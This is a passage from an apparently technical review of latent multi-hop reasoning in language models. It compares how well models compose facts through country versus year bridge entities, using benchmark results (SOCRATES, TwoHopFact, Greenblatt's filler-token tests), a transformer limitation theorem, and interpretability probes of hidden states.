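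The country result may come entirely from anthem questions. GPT-4o gave 438 correct latent answers on SOCRATES, of which about 27% (roughly 117) were to country questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 434, of which about 22% (roughly 96) were to country questions. The dataset has 123 anthem questions, so either model could have got all its correct country answers from anthem questions and missed every ISO code question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues recommend analysing each composition type separately, but they group their scores by bridge type, so their results don't rule this out.

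The dataset started with 21 composition types and about 100,000 questions. The search for shared documents left 17 types and about 32,000 questions, and only a sample of the year questions was kept because there were so many. Founding year is the only second relation left with two types of bridge entity, with 7 questions about countries and 25 about universities. With only 7 country questions, a single answer changes the score by 14 points.

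### Other differences between the two groups

A model may have more trouble recalling the first-hop fact when the bridge entity is a year, even if it has learned that fact. A university's country is related to many other facts the model has learned about the university, such as its language and city, while its founding year is related to fewer.

The second relation may also be harder. Cambodia has one national anthem, whereas 1954 has laureates in several Nobel categories, and neighboring years have their own. A model looking up a laureate therefore has many similar wrong answers to avoid, such as Camus for 1946.

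The number of possible bridges and the number of heads per bridge also vary, partly by design. Yang, Kassner and colleagues looked for relations with many possible bridges, many heads per bridge and a wide range of answers, because this makes the answers hard to guess. They avoided blood types, for example, because there are so few. A birth year can have thousands of heads, while many countries have only a few dozen universities. More heads per bridge means more training on the step into the bridge, but no more on the step from the bridge to the answer.

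Finally, the exclusions differed by relation. For questions that start from a birth year, the team dropped cases where the event took place in the person's own country. For country questions, it dropped heads whose country GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess from the name. Both rules remove lucky guesses but may not make the two groups harder by the same amount.

### Results for 52 composition types

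TwoHopFact, the set of 45,595 prompts that Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested on LLaMA 2, varies the relations much more. It has 52 composition types, with bridges that are countries, cities, organisations, people, fictional characters, novels or films, but never years.

The team looked for signs that the model recalls the bridge entity (the first hop) and uses it (the second hop), rather than scoring its answers. The table compares LLaMA 2 7B's average over all types with its results on types the team singled out as strong.

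| Share of prompts showing the effect | Chance | All types | A strong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop | 50% | 71% | 97% (president of the country with a given anthem) |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% | 86% (founder of a person's undergraduate university) |
| Both hops together | 25% | 46% | 68% (anthem of the country with a given capital) |

Both hops occurred together in more than 64% of prompts for 7 of the 52 types in the 7B model, 3 in the 13B model and 12 in the 70B model. These 12 are the 23% of types for which the paper's abstract claims a two-step path in more than 80% of prompts, but the detailed results use the lower threshold of 64%, which is 80% multiplied by 80%. When the team changed the relation in the comparison prompt instead of the head entity, only 3, 3 and 9 types passed this threshold. The paper also reports types with weak or almost no evidence of two-step reasoning,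 but doesn't name them in its discussion.

In the strongest type for both hops, the bridge is a country and the second relation is its anthem, as in most of the country questions in SOCRATES. The paper's example of this type is the anthem of the country led by Lazarus Chakwera, but the paper lists that question under a different type, the anthem of a president's country. The result could belong to either type, but in both the answer is a country's anthem.

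TwoHopFact also comes closer than SOCRATES to separating the effect of the relations from that of the bridge. Its prompts identify a country by its capital, president or anthem and then ask for one of the other two, which gives six types with the same kind of bridge. One of them, the president of the country with a given anthem, showed strong evidence for each hop separately in all three models. So country bridges do well with more than one second relation, not only when the question asks for the anthem. The first relations are easy, though, since a capital such as Zagreb strongly suggests its country. The second hop can also be strong when the bridge is not a country, as in questions that ask for the founder of a university.

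Each figure is the peak across the model's layers, which inflates the results for types with few prompts, and the type about presidents and anthems has only 38. The team also did not filter out prompts whose head and answer appear together in a document. The most important limitation is that a prompt can show both effects even when the model gives the wrong answer.

### Nine models on real-world questions

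Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, did score answers, and found even larger differences between kinds of question. Most of the paper's first version, from November 2024, concerns invented facts, which models could not combine latently after learning them from separate documents. One experiment instead tested nine models on real facts from the question set of Biran and colleagues. The models were three sizes of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

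The researchers drew 1,500 questions at random from about 71,600. As in SOCRATES, they left out questions that a model could guess from an ablated prompt or whose individual facts it didn't know. Without chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the test, did so in about half. With chain of thought, the models answered at least some questions correctly in most categories.

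Uneven latent performance is therefore not specific to SOCRATES or its filters. The failures are more informative than the successes, because Balesni and colleagues did not remove questions whose head and answer appear in the same documents, so the models scored zero even with shortcuts available. Balesni and colleagues suspect that many of the successes reflect memorised answers or facts that appeared together in training.

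A small sample can also produce a score of zero. If a model could answer 10% of the questions in a category and only ten usable questions remained, it would get all ten wrong about 35% of the time. Some categories with a score of zero may therefore have a true success rate that is low but not zero.

The test cannot show what makes a category hard. A category such as "the spouse of the performer of a song" fixes the head type, the first relation, the bridge type and the second relation. Comparing it with another category changes several of these together, as does comparing countries with years in SOCRATES.

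### Does the number of possible bridges set a limit?

Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe relations through a year as having high arity, meaning many possible values. They cite a proof by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, that composing such relations is harder.

In one setup, the prompt contains two lists of facts followed by a question that combines them. For example, the first list gives each person's mother ("the mother of John is Helen"), the second gives each mother's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), and the question is about the profession of John's mother. Each list has n entries, and a single transformer layer has to produce the answer at the position of the question.

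Their theorem is that the layer cannot always answer correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of attention heads, d is the length of the vector that each head outputs, and p is the number of bits used to store each number.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Xavier knows the question, which is about John. Grace knows the list of mothers, and Faye knows the list of professions. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace tells him "Helen". Faye doesn't know that Helen is the one who matters, so she has to send her whole list. With n mothers and n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If she sends fewer, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right when the question is about an entry where they differ.

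The same restriction applies to an attention head. Its output at the question's position is a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, and the professions affect it only through two sums, a vector of d numbers and a single number, which together take (d + 1)p bits. All H heads together therefore carry H(d + 1)p bits about the professions. The layer needs at least n log₂ n bits to always find the right answer, because otherwise Faye could use it to send her list in a message too short to hold it.

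Peng and colleagues also show that if the layer falls short by R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p bits, it gives a wrong answer with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible lists and questions.

Suppose a layer has 32 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits. It can carry 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, so the limit applies only to lists of more than about 5,300 entries. Countries and years are far below that:

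| Possible bridges | Number (n) | Bits needed (n log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | about 200 | about 1,530 |
| Years since the first Nobel Prizes, 1901–2024 | 124 | about 860 |

The sets of possible countries and years are similar in size, with slightly fewer years. Other events have even fewer years, since the Masters began in 1934 and the G7 summits in 1975. If the number of possible bridges made questions hard, country questions should be slightly harder than year questions, but the best models did more than ten times better on the country questions. A larger set of possible answers doesn't explain the gap either. Even if the laureate for each year could be any of a million people, a complete list would take only about 2,500 bits.

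The number of heads per bridge doesn't matter in the proof, because Grace can send Xavier unlimited information. Peng and colleagues point out that the proof makes almost no use of the first list. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many birthplaces and then asks where Einstein was born, which involves no composition. The theorem limits a layer's ability to look up one entry in a very long list before it knows which entry it needs.

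The theorem also concerns facts given in the prompt, while models answering SOCRATES questions recall them from training. It covers only one layer, and those models have dozens. After one layer, the question's position can hold "Helen", and the next layer can attend only to her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers, though they suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness.

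Later work extends the theory but does not change the conclusion about countries and years. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) treats each attention layer as one round of communication and proves a hardness result for L layers composing a sequence of functions whose length grows with L. Two hops are a short sequence for a network of 32 or 80 layers. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) restates the one-layer limit in terms of vector size, which must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length.

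### A design that would separate the factors

A fair comparison would change the bridge and keep everything else the same, but this is impossible to do completely. A first relation always returns the same type of entity, so "birth year" can never lead to a country. Most second relations also accept only one type, since a year has no anthem. A simple statistical model shows the problem:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b(bridge type) + c(r1) + d(r2)

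Here a is a constant, and b, c and d measure how much each part of the question helps or hurts. In the country and year questions of SOCRATES, each first or second relation occurs with only one bridge type. Raising b for countries and lowering d for anthems, ISO codes and founding years by the same amount would therefore leave the model's fit unchanged.

Facts that depend on both a country and a year offer a way around part of this. ABBA represented Sweden at Eurovision in 1974, and a question can describe either the year or the country:

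| Question | Bridge entity |
|---|---|
| Who represented Sweden at Eurovision in the year Leonardo DiCaprio was born? | 1974 |
| Who represented Greta Garbo's country of birth at Eurovision in 1974? | Sweden |

Both questions need the same second fact and have the same answer. If models did much better on the second question across many such pairs, the second fact could not be the reason. A shortcut filter would remove these two examples because the people and the band are too famous, but a researcher could build pairs from obscure people and less famous entries.

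The first relation would still differ between the two questions, so a researcher could use several first relations for each bridge type, such as birth year and founding year for years, and birth country and university location for countries. They could then match the relations on how confidently the model recalls the single fact. If countries kept their advantage across all relations, the bridge type would be the best explanation. If scores varied as much among the country relations as between countries and years, the relations would matter more.

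SOCRATES already has enough data to test the effect of changing the first relation while keeping the bridge type and second relation the same. It has 4,484 questions that go from a birth year to a winner and 632 that go from a university's founding year to a winner. At a success rate of about 6%, the sampling error for the smaller group would be about one percentage point, small enough to detect a founding-year score of 10%. There are too few country questions for the same test, with 101 anthem questions that start from a university and 22 that start from a person.

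None of these three studies uses the full design. Yang, Kassner and colleagues vary the relations for year bridges but use no relation with both country and year bridges. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues combine the same second relation with different types of bridge, such as asking for the headquarters of both companies and universities, but they include no years and do not measure whether the answers are correct. Balesni and colleagues measure whether answers are correct across many categories but do not match the relations between them.

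## Can models compose through years and other numbers at all?

The best models of 2024 answered about 6% of the year questions in SOCRATES. This could mean that language models can't use a number as a bridge entity. In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a relevant test in which most of the bridge entities are whole numbers.

### The questions

Greenblatt started with questions whose answer is a whole number and put that number inside a second question. His example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

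The first number is an element's atomic number, a person's age at death, the size of a US state's delegation to the House of Representatives or of the lower house of its legislature, or the answer to a trivia question written by Claude Opus 4.5. That number then selects an element, a US state (by the order in which the states joined the Union) or the winner of an award. The awards are Miss America, the four acting Oscars, and the Nobel Prizes in peace, chemistry, physics and literature in years with a single winner. The table gives one example of each kind, and only the first example is Greenblatt's.

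| | Element | State | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head entity | Nikola Tesla | Mozart | tin |
| First relation | age at death | age at death | atomic number |
| Bridge entity | 86 | 35 | 50, which becomes 1950 |
| Second relation | element with that atomic number | state that joined in that position | Nobel laureate in Literature |
| Answer entity | radon | West Virginia | Bertrand Russell |

Ages and atomic numbers are too small to be the year of a modern award, so the award questions add 1900, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of tin))?" The addition is an extra step, though a small one for a two-digit number, since it only puts "19" in front. The model still has to convert 50 to 1950, without writing either number, before it can recall Bertrand Russell. In SOCRATES, the model recalls the year directly as a fact about a person or university.

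Some of the two-hop questions state the number and have another kind of entity as their bridge. When a question asks for the motto of the 35th state, for example, the bridge is West Virginia. Three of the ten random two-hop examples that Greenblatt published are like this, with a state or a film star as the bridge.

### Guessing and memorised answers

Greenblatt used facts that models learn in ordinary training, because models are much worse at combining invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the retitled version of Balesni and colleagues' paper, reports that their accuracy on invented facts is at chance level.

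To limit lucky guesses, he chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score below 5%, and he did the same for the hidden intermediate values. To limit memorised answers, he combined largely unrelated subjects and never used the same type of template twice in one question. He also avoided steps so familiar that they hardly need a look-up. For example, the phrase "17th US president" appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it as another name for him.

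Unlike Yang, Kassner and colleagues, he did not search training text for documents that mention both the head and the answer. That search would surely have excluded some of his questions, since pages on the history of physics must mention both Tesla and radon. But such pages also mention many other elements, and nothing in them favors radon, so skipping the search probably matters less here than it would for questions that link a university to its country's anthem.

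### The scores

Greenblatt ran the questions with and without filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no relevant content. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, written out after the question. The model writes out no reasoning in either condition. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at, but no more layers.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, no filler | 46% | 17% |
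| Two hops, filler | 60% | 31% |
| Three hops, no filler | 18% | 5% |
| Three hops, filler | 34% | 7% |

GPT-4, the oldest of the three models, got 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three under its best-performing condition. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models did not always do better.

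Guessing explains little of the higher scores. Suppose a model follows the chain on a share x of the questions and guesses on the rest, and 5% of its guesses are correct. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% then gives 0.60 = x + 0.05(1 − x), so x is about 58%. The same calculation gives 27% for Opus 4 but only 5% for GPT-4, so up to half of GPT-4's correct answers could be lucky guesses.

The gain from filler is also hard to explain if the answers were memorised. A model that had stored an association between Tesla and radon would gain little from 300 irrelevant numbers, but a model that has to find 86 first might use the extra positions to do so.

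The Gemini figures need more caution than the Claude ones, because Google offers no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the start of the model's reply, showing it 20 worked examples, and counting any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to AI companies, and Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter returning the text. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Two things count against it: he capped replies at 20 tokens, and Gemini was near chance on four-hop questions, which reasoning should make easy. The unusual set-up could also have lowered the scores.

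### Scores on questions that all go through a number

Overall accuracy could overstate how well models compose through numbers, because some questions have a state or a person as the bridge. If those questions make up 30% of the set, as in the ten published examples, and Opus 4 got all of them right, it would have needed almost no correct answers on the number questions to reach 31%. In the same worst case, Gemini 3 Pro would still have answered about 43% of the number questions correctly.

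A second set of questions closes this loophole. To test how much scores depend on the choice of facts, Greenblatt kept only the facts he thought models would recall most readily. He dropped the questions about seats in state legislatures, and for the second step he kept only the element with a given atomic number and the state with a given place in the order of joining the Union, so the bridge entity is always a whole number. With filler, Opus 4 got 52% right and Gemini 3 Pro 53%.

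Both models can use a number as a bridge about half the time, at least with well-known facts. On this subset, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, as expected with easier facts, but Gemini 3 Pro unexpectedly fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt's best explanation, held with low confidence, is that Gemini 3 Pro recalls award winners unusually well and lost that advantage when he removed the award questions. He thinks it less likely that the new set's worked examples disrupted the Gemini workaround. If he is right about the award questions, scores for the same kind of bridge can differ considerably depending on the second relation.

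The subset contains no years. The best evidence on years comes from the three-hop questions. Greenblatt published ten that Gemini 3 Pro got right and ten that it got wrong. Eight of the ten successes go through a year of the form 1900 + X, compared with one of the ten failures, though Greenblatt saw no very strong pattern in the examples. Two of the eight are especially long, requiring the model to find a state from its place in the order of joining the Union, recall how many counties it has, add that number to 1900 and name the winner of that year's award.

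Four of the failures also ask about an Oscar winner, but they identify the ceremony by number, such as the 46th Academy Awards, instead of by year. Greenblatt does not say how he picked the twenty questions, but if they are representative, Gemini 3 Pro found winners more easily from a year than from a ceremony number. This is only suggestive evidence against the idea that years make especially bad bridges.

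### Why these scores can't be compared with SOCRATES

The 60% and 6% results don't show a tenfold improvement in two years, because the tests differ in several ways. Some of these differences widen the gap between the results and others narrow it.

Unlike latent composability, Greenblatt's accuracy counts every question, so a model loses points when it does not know one of the single facts. In his tests, Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Missing facts therefore probably have little effect on recent models' scores, but GPT-4 may have lost points because it had not learned some of the facts.

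Other differences favour Greenblatt's models. The 60% figure was measured with filler, which Yang, Kassner and colleagues did not use, so 46% would be the fairer comparison. His head entities are chemical elements, US states and famous dead people, which appear often in training data, whereas many of the people in SOCRATES are obscure. He also did not remove, for each model, the questions it could guess from an incomplete prompt.

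The two tests also use different relations and have no models in common. The closest comparison is between GPT-4, which scored 9.7% on Greenblatt's questions, and GPT-4o, which scored 5.7% on the year questions in SOCRATES. These low scores suggest that older models were poor at chaining through numbers in general, but they can't establish it.

A more basic limit is that Greenblatt's set has no questions that go through a country. His results refute the strong claim that numbers cannot serve as bridges, but they don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would still do better with countries. He also used few templates, as he acknowledges, so the scores could change considerably with other kinds of number question.

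### Finding a number and using it

In a related experiment, Greenblatt tested separately whether models can add two recalled numbers and whether they can use the sum as a bridge. One set of questions asked for the sum, such as an atomic number plus an age at death. The other asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
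| Element whose atomic number is the sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The final look-up is easy by itself, since Opus 4.5 knows practically every element by its atomic number. If it could use an unwritten sum as readily as a number in the prompt, it should have scored near 85% on the second set, but it scored less than a tenth of that. The second set's facts differ slightly because it leaves out atomic numbers as addends, though this can hardly explain a gap of 78 points. A model that can compute a number without writing it down may still fail to use it to look up a fact.

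In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, doing sums of this kind. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden states at the filler tokens and ranked the numbers that appeared. The recalled fact, here 35, was among the top two in 84.8% of the correctly answered examples.

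They also tested whether the model uses the information stored at these positions. They took two questions with the same addend but different facts, and replaced what the model had stored at the filler tokens of one question with what it had stored at those of the other. With 100 dots as filler, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, but the model gave that answer outright in only 13% of cases. So an unwritten number does influence the answer.

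When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled facts, the first appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model failed, both facts were present but the sum was missing. These tasks end with a sum, so they don't test whether the model could use the sum to look up another fact. But if the sum forms only in the last layers, few layers remain for another look-up, which would fit the low scores on the element questions.

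### Models from later in 2026

In September 2026, Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 questions he wrote. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. Several questions have a number near the end of the chain. To answer one of them, the model must recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number.

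Astra answered this question correctly 20 times out of 20, and Sol 6 out of 20. Longer versions of the question describe Belgrade instead of naming it.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| Farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
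| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The numbers here are small, since few surnames have more than a dozen letters, so a lucky guess is much more likely than in Greenblatt's questions. Lucky guesses may explain some of Sol's 30% but can't explain Astra's 100%. When the question named the city, Astra got both the letter count and the element right every time, so the number was not an obstacle by itself. Astra's score fell as the description of the city grew longer.

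Subramani acknowledges that the test is informal. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it handles questions of that type. He can't rule out that Astra skips some steps, though he thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions. One of his hypotheses is that Astra benefits from looping, in which a network passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once and so gets several chances to recall a fact. He has not tested it.

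### A birth-year task that small models fail

Greenblatt's and Subramani's results concern very large models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 much smaller models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size.

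He gave them a two-hop question with all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more each say that a new person "was born in the same year as" one of the first three. The question then asks for the birth year of one of the new people. The names and years are random, so the model can't rely on facts it learned in training. Picking one of the three years at random would score 33.3%.

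Nearly all the models scored within 5 points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. A model would score 50% if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. The models had no trouble reading the facts, since all of them scored at least 99% when the prompt stated the birth year they had to give.

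Allen-Zhu then replaced the birth years with cities, colleges and full birth dates, and tried other wordings. Accuracy on the two-hop questions stayed near chance. These models therefore could not follow the link whatever attribute they had to return, not only when it was a year.

Not all models fail this way. The 15 larger open models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt contained the facts. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with the facts for every step and repeated the question, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Allen-Zhu tested his models straight after pretraining, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and gave them no worked examples. He suspects that their training text contained too few examples of this kind of reasoning.

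Allen-Zhu's questions also differ from the year questions in SOCRATES because the year is the answer, and the bridge is the person who shares the birth year. Changing the year to a city therefore changes the answer but not the bridge. Almost every score was already at the guessing level, so years could not score lower than cities. The result shows that a model can fail a two-hop question about a year for reasons unrelated to the year, but not that years and cities make equally good bridges.

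## Do models represent a country more clearly than a year?

Newer models can use an unwritten number as a bridge, but the best models of 2024 seldom managed it with years, possibly because models form a weaker internal representation of a year than of a country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest a related reason why chain of thought helps. If a model writes "1954", the second look-up starts from a clear representation of that year in the early layers. If it answers without writing the year, that representation may form late or not at all.

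The idea can be tested at one token. In a question about "the year Ryan Cayabyab was born", "born" is the first token at which the network has processed the whole description. For the description to act as the subject of the second fact, the hidden state at "born" must encode 1954 while enough layers remain to look up Linus Pauling. The gap in scores would follow if the state at the end of "the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is located" usually encodes Cambodia but the state at "born" seldom encodes 1954.

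### Extracting bridges from Mistral 7B

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B v0.3, an open model with 32 layers, using only questions for which the model could recall both single facts. They applied Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to put one of its hidden states into words. For each question, they copied the hidden state at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity and, separately, at the last token of the whole question.

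Yang, Kassner and colleagues inserted the copied state at the placeholder "x" after three short entries, on the video game StarCraft, the actor Leonardo DiCaprio and the company Samsung. Each entry repeats the name before describing it. The StarCraft entry replaced one about Syria that Biran and colleagues had used, because a country among the examples could have biased the comparison.

The team copied from every layer of the original question into every layer of the second prompt, for roughly 1,000 combinations. For each combination, the model sampled three continuations, and the extraction counted as a success if any of them contained the bridge entity. This rule is generous, because if each continuation has a 20% chance of containing the bridge, at least one of three independent continuations will contain it 49% of the time.

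Country bridges were decoded more often than year bridges, which matches the difference in latent composability. The paper shows the rates as heat maps with one cell for each pair of layers, and it omits cities and universities because too few questions remained. The result supports the idea that country bridges are clearer, but it gives little evidence about whether they form sooner, since the paper doesn't claim that countries appear in earlier layers than years.

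### Problems with the comparison

The experiment compares two groups of questions in one small model. SOCRATES has at most 166 country questions, and Mistral 7B doesn't know the facts behind some of them. If 60 remained after removing those, an extraction rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 6 points. The groups also differ in their relations, so something other than how clearly the model represents the bridge could cause both the higher extraction rate and the higher score.

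The success rule may also favour countries. It counts any output that contains the bridge entity, so a hidden state that still encodes the university could pass. A model describing that university might write that it is a public university in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, and "Cambodia" would count as an extracted bridge. A description of Ryan Cayabyab would probably mention that he is a Filipino musician but could easily omit his birth year. The country rate may therefore include cases where the model was only describing the head entity.

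The wording of the questions also matters. The team wrote four templates for each relation and picked one at random. "The birth country of [person]" ends with the person's name, while "[person]'s year of birth" ends with "birth". The last token of the first phrase is part of the head entity's name, which makes the hidden state there even more likely to describe the head.

All three entries in the target prompt describe things with proper names. A year can fill the same slot, but encyclopaedia-style definitions of years are rarer than those of countries. The extraction rate is a lower bound on the true rate for both types and could fall further short for years, so a difference in extraction rates doesn't establish a difference in true rates.

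Each problem has a fairly simple control:

| Problem | Control | Result that would support the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| One small model | Repeat the test on larger open models | Models that answer more year questions also yield more year bridges |
| Two groups that differ in many ways | Compare solved and failed questions within the year group | Bridges come out more often from the solved questions |
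| Descriptions of a university mention its country | Count only outputs that begin with the bridge, and test phrases that name the university without asking for its country | The gap remains after subtracting these accidental mentions |
| Phrases end on different words | Use "the birth country of" and "the birth year of" with the same people | The gap remains |
| The prompt suits names better than years | Add years to the examples, and copy states from a written "1954" and a written "Cambodia" | Written years come out as reliably as written countries, but described years don't |

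The last control gives a scale for the others because it measures how much the method can detect for each type. Suppose the method detected countries 60% of the time when they were described and 90% when they were written out, and years 20% of the time when described and 30% when written out. Described countries would lead described years by 40 points, but for both types the described rate would be two thirds of the written rate.

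### Years split into digits

Mistral's tokenizer makes the last problem worse. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B v0.3 splits a one-digit number into two tokens, a leading space and the digit, and a two-digit number into three. On the same pattern, "1954" would take five tokens, four of them single digits.

Other models split numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the families that use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left would split 1954 into "195" and "4".

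This matters for Patchscopes because the model has to recover all four digits from the single vector copied to "x". If "1954" were in the prompt, the model could copy each digit from its own position. The first two digits provide little information, since nearly every year in SOCRATES starts with 19, so the test depends on getting the last two right. An output of "1956" would count as a complete failure, even if the state encoded the right decade.

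The logit lens would work even worse when the bridge entity is a year, because it usually checks the entity's first token, and in Mistral that token is the same for 1954 and 1946.

Digit tokens also weaken the check that the model can recall the single fact. When Mistral completes "Ryan Cayabyab's year of birth is", it generates the year over several forward passes, so it can produce "19" first and then recall the "5" and the "4" with the earlier digits already in its input. It can therefore pass the check without ever holding the complete year in one hidden state, which a latent two-hop answer requires. Countries have this problem much less, because the first token or two of a country's name usually determine the rest. This is an inference from how the tokens work, and the SOCRATES experiment doesn't test it.

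A single hidden state can hold all the digits of a written number. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes, which are small models that read a property out of a hidden state. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B the numbers up to 2000 and looked at the last token of each. Their probes represent each digit t as a point on a circle:

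circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

On numbers not seen in training, the probes recovered every digit 92% of the time for Mistral and 91% for Llama. Probes that treated the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 points were right less than 1% of the time. A method that looks for a year as a single unit could therefore miss information that the model stores digit by digit.

These numbers were all written in the input, so the result doesn't show that models represent a described year the same way. As a control, a researcher could train the digit probes on written years and apply them to the state at "born" in "the year Ryan Cayabyab was born". Random guessing would get the last two digits right about 1% of the time. If the probes decoded 5 and 4 where Patchscopes found nothing, the low extraction rate for years would be partly due to Patchscopes. If they decoded the 5 but not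 the 4, the model would have represented the year only approximately. The probes could plausibly transfer, since Levy and Geva report that they also work on numbers written out as words.

Splitting years into single digits can't explain all the low scores. Levy and Geva say Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one token for every number below 1,000, but it scored only 6.7% on year questions. With two tokens per year, however, a model can still work out the last digit in a second forward pass.

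*How to Leverage Digit Embeddings to Represent Numbers?* (2024) adds that a model with digit tokens has to learn to combine them, and may not be trained on rare numbers often enough to do so well. This matters less for twentieth-century years, which are common in text.

### How models encode a birth year

Other studies have looked for years in hidden states without Patchscopes. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people. They took the hidden state at the last token of each name, about 30% of the way through the network's layers, and fitted a regression that predicts the model's answer from a few directions in that state. Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional state explained 91% of the variance in birth years. The regression failed when they shuffled the years or used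 random vectors.

So a person's name alone brings up birth-year information well before the final layers. But an R² of 0.91 still leaves a large error. The typical error of such a regression is the spread of the data times √(1 − R²). If the birth years had a standard deviation of 50 years, the typical error would be 50 × √0.09, or 15 years. That is enough to place a person in roughly the right era, but a question about a Nobel laureate needs the exact year. The model can state exact years, so the remaining precision must lie outside these few directions.

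Heinzerling and Inui also tested how changing the state affects the answer. Llama 2 13B correctly outputs 1902 when asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. As the researchers pushed the state further along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and then 2012. The years increased as expected, but the last small step moved the answer by 44 years. The direction roughly controls whether the answer is earlier or later, but the researchers couldn't use it to select a particular year.

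*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. The model has to recall and compare two birth years but answers only yes or no, so the years stay unwritten, like the bridge entity in a two-hop question. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, a regression on the hidden state at each name predicted the birth year with an R² above 0.8.

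Shifting the second person's state along the main birth-year direction changed the yes-or-no answer far more often than shifting it in a random direction. In Mistral the effect peaked around layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16, halfway through the network, presumably because the model had by then moved the relevant information out of the name's position. This shows that Mistral can use a year that it has not written. A rough year is enough, though, to order two people born decades apart. Even so, Mistral answered only 67% of the comparisons correctly with the best prompt, against 50% for guessing.

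A third line of work starts from years written in the prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) studies how a model picks the right verb tense for a given year. In OLMo 2 7B, a single direction at the year's last token, from layer 4 to layer 22, carries the information the model uses to pick the tense. Replacing its value with the value from another year changed the tense the model predicted. The same search found no such direction in an untrained network, or for phrases that don't contain a year.

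A written year therefore has at least one attribute, tense, attached to it from layer 4 onward, as Geva and colleagues found with other attributes for subjects such as Joe Montana. This means models can treat a year as the subject of a fact. But tense is a very coarse attribute, and a model can choose it without telling 1954 from 1946.

These studies don't show that models represent countries more clearly than years, because they didn't measure how clearly models encode a country. The closest property they tested is the latitude of places, which Heinzerling and Inui could predict about as well as some of the other properties. The studies do suggest a possible reason for the Patchscopes result. Models clearly hold some birth-year information early on, but the evidence that a single hidden state encodes an exact year is strong only when the year is written out.

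### Why a readable bridge may still be unusable

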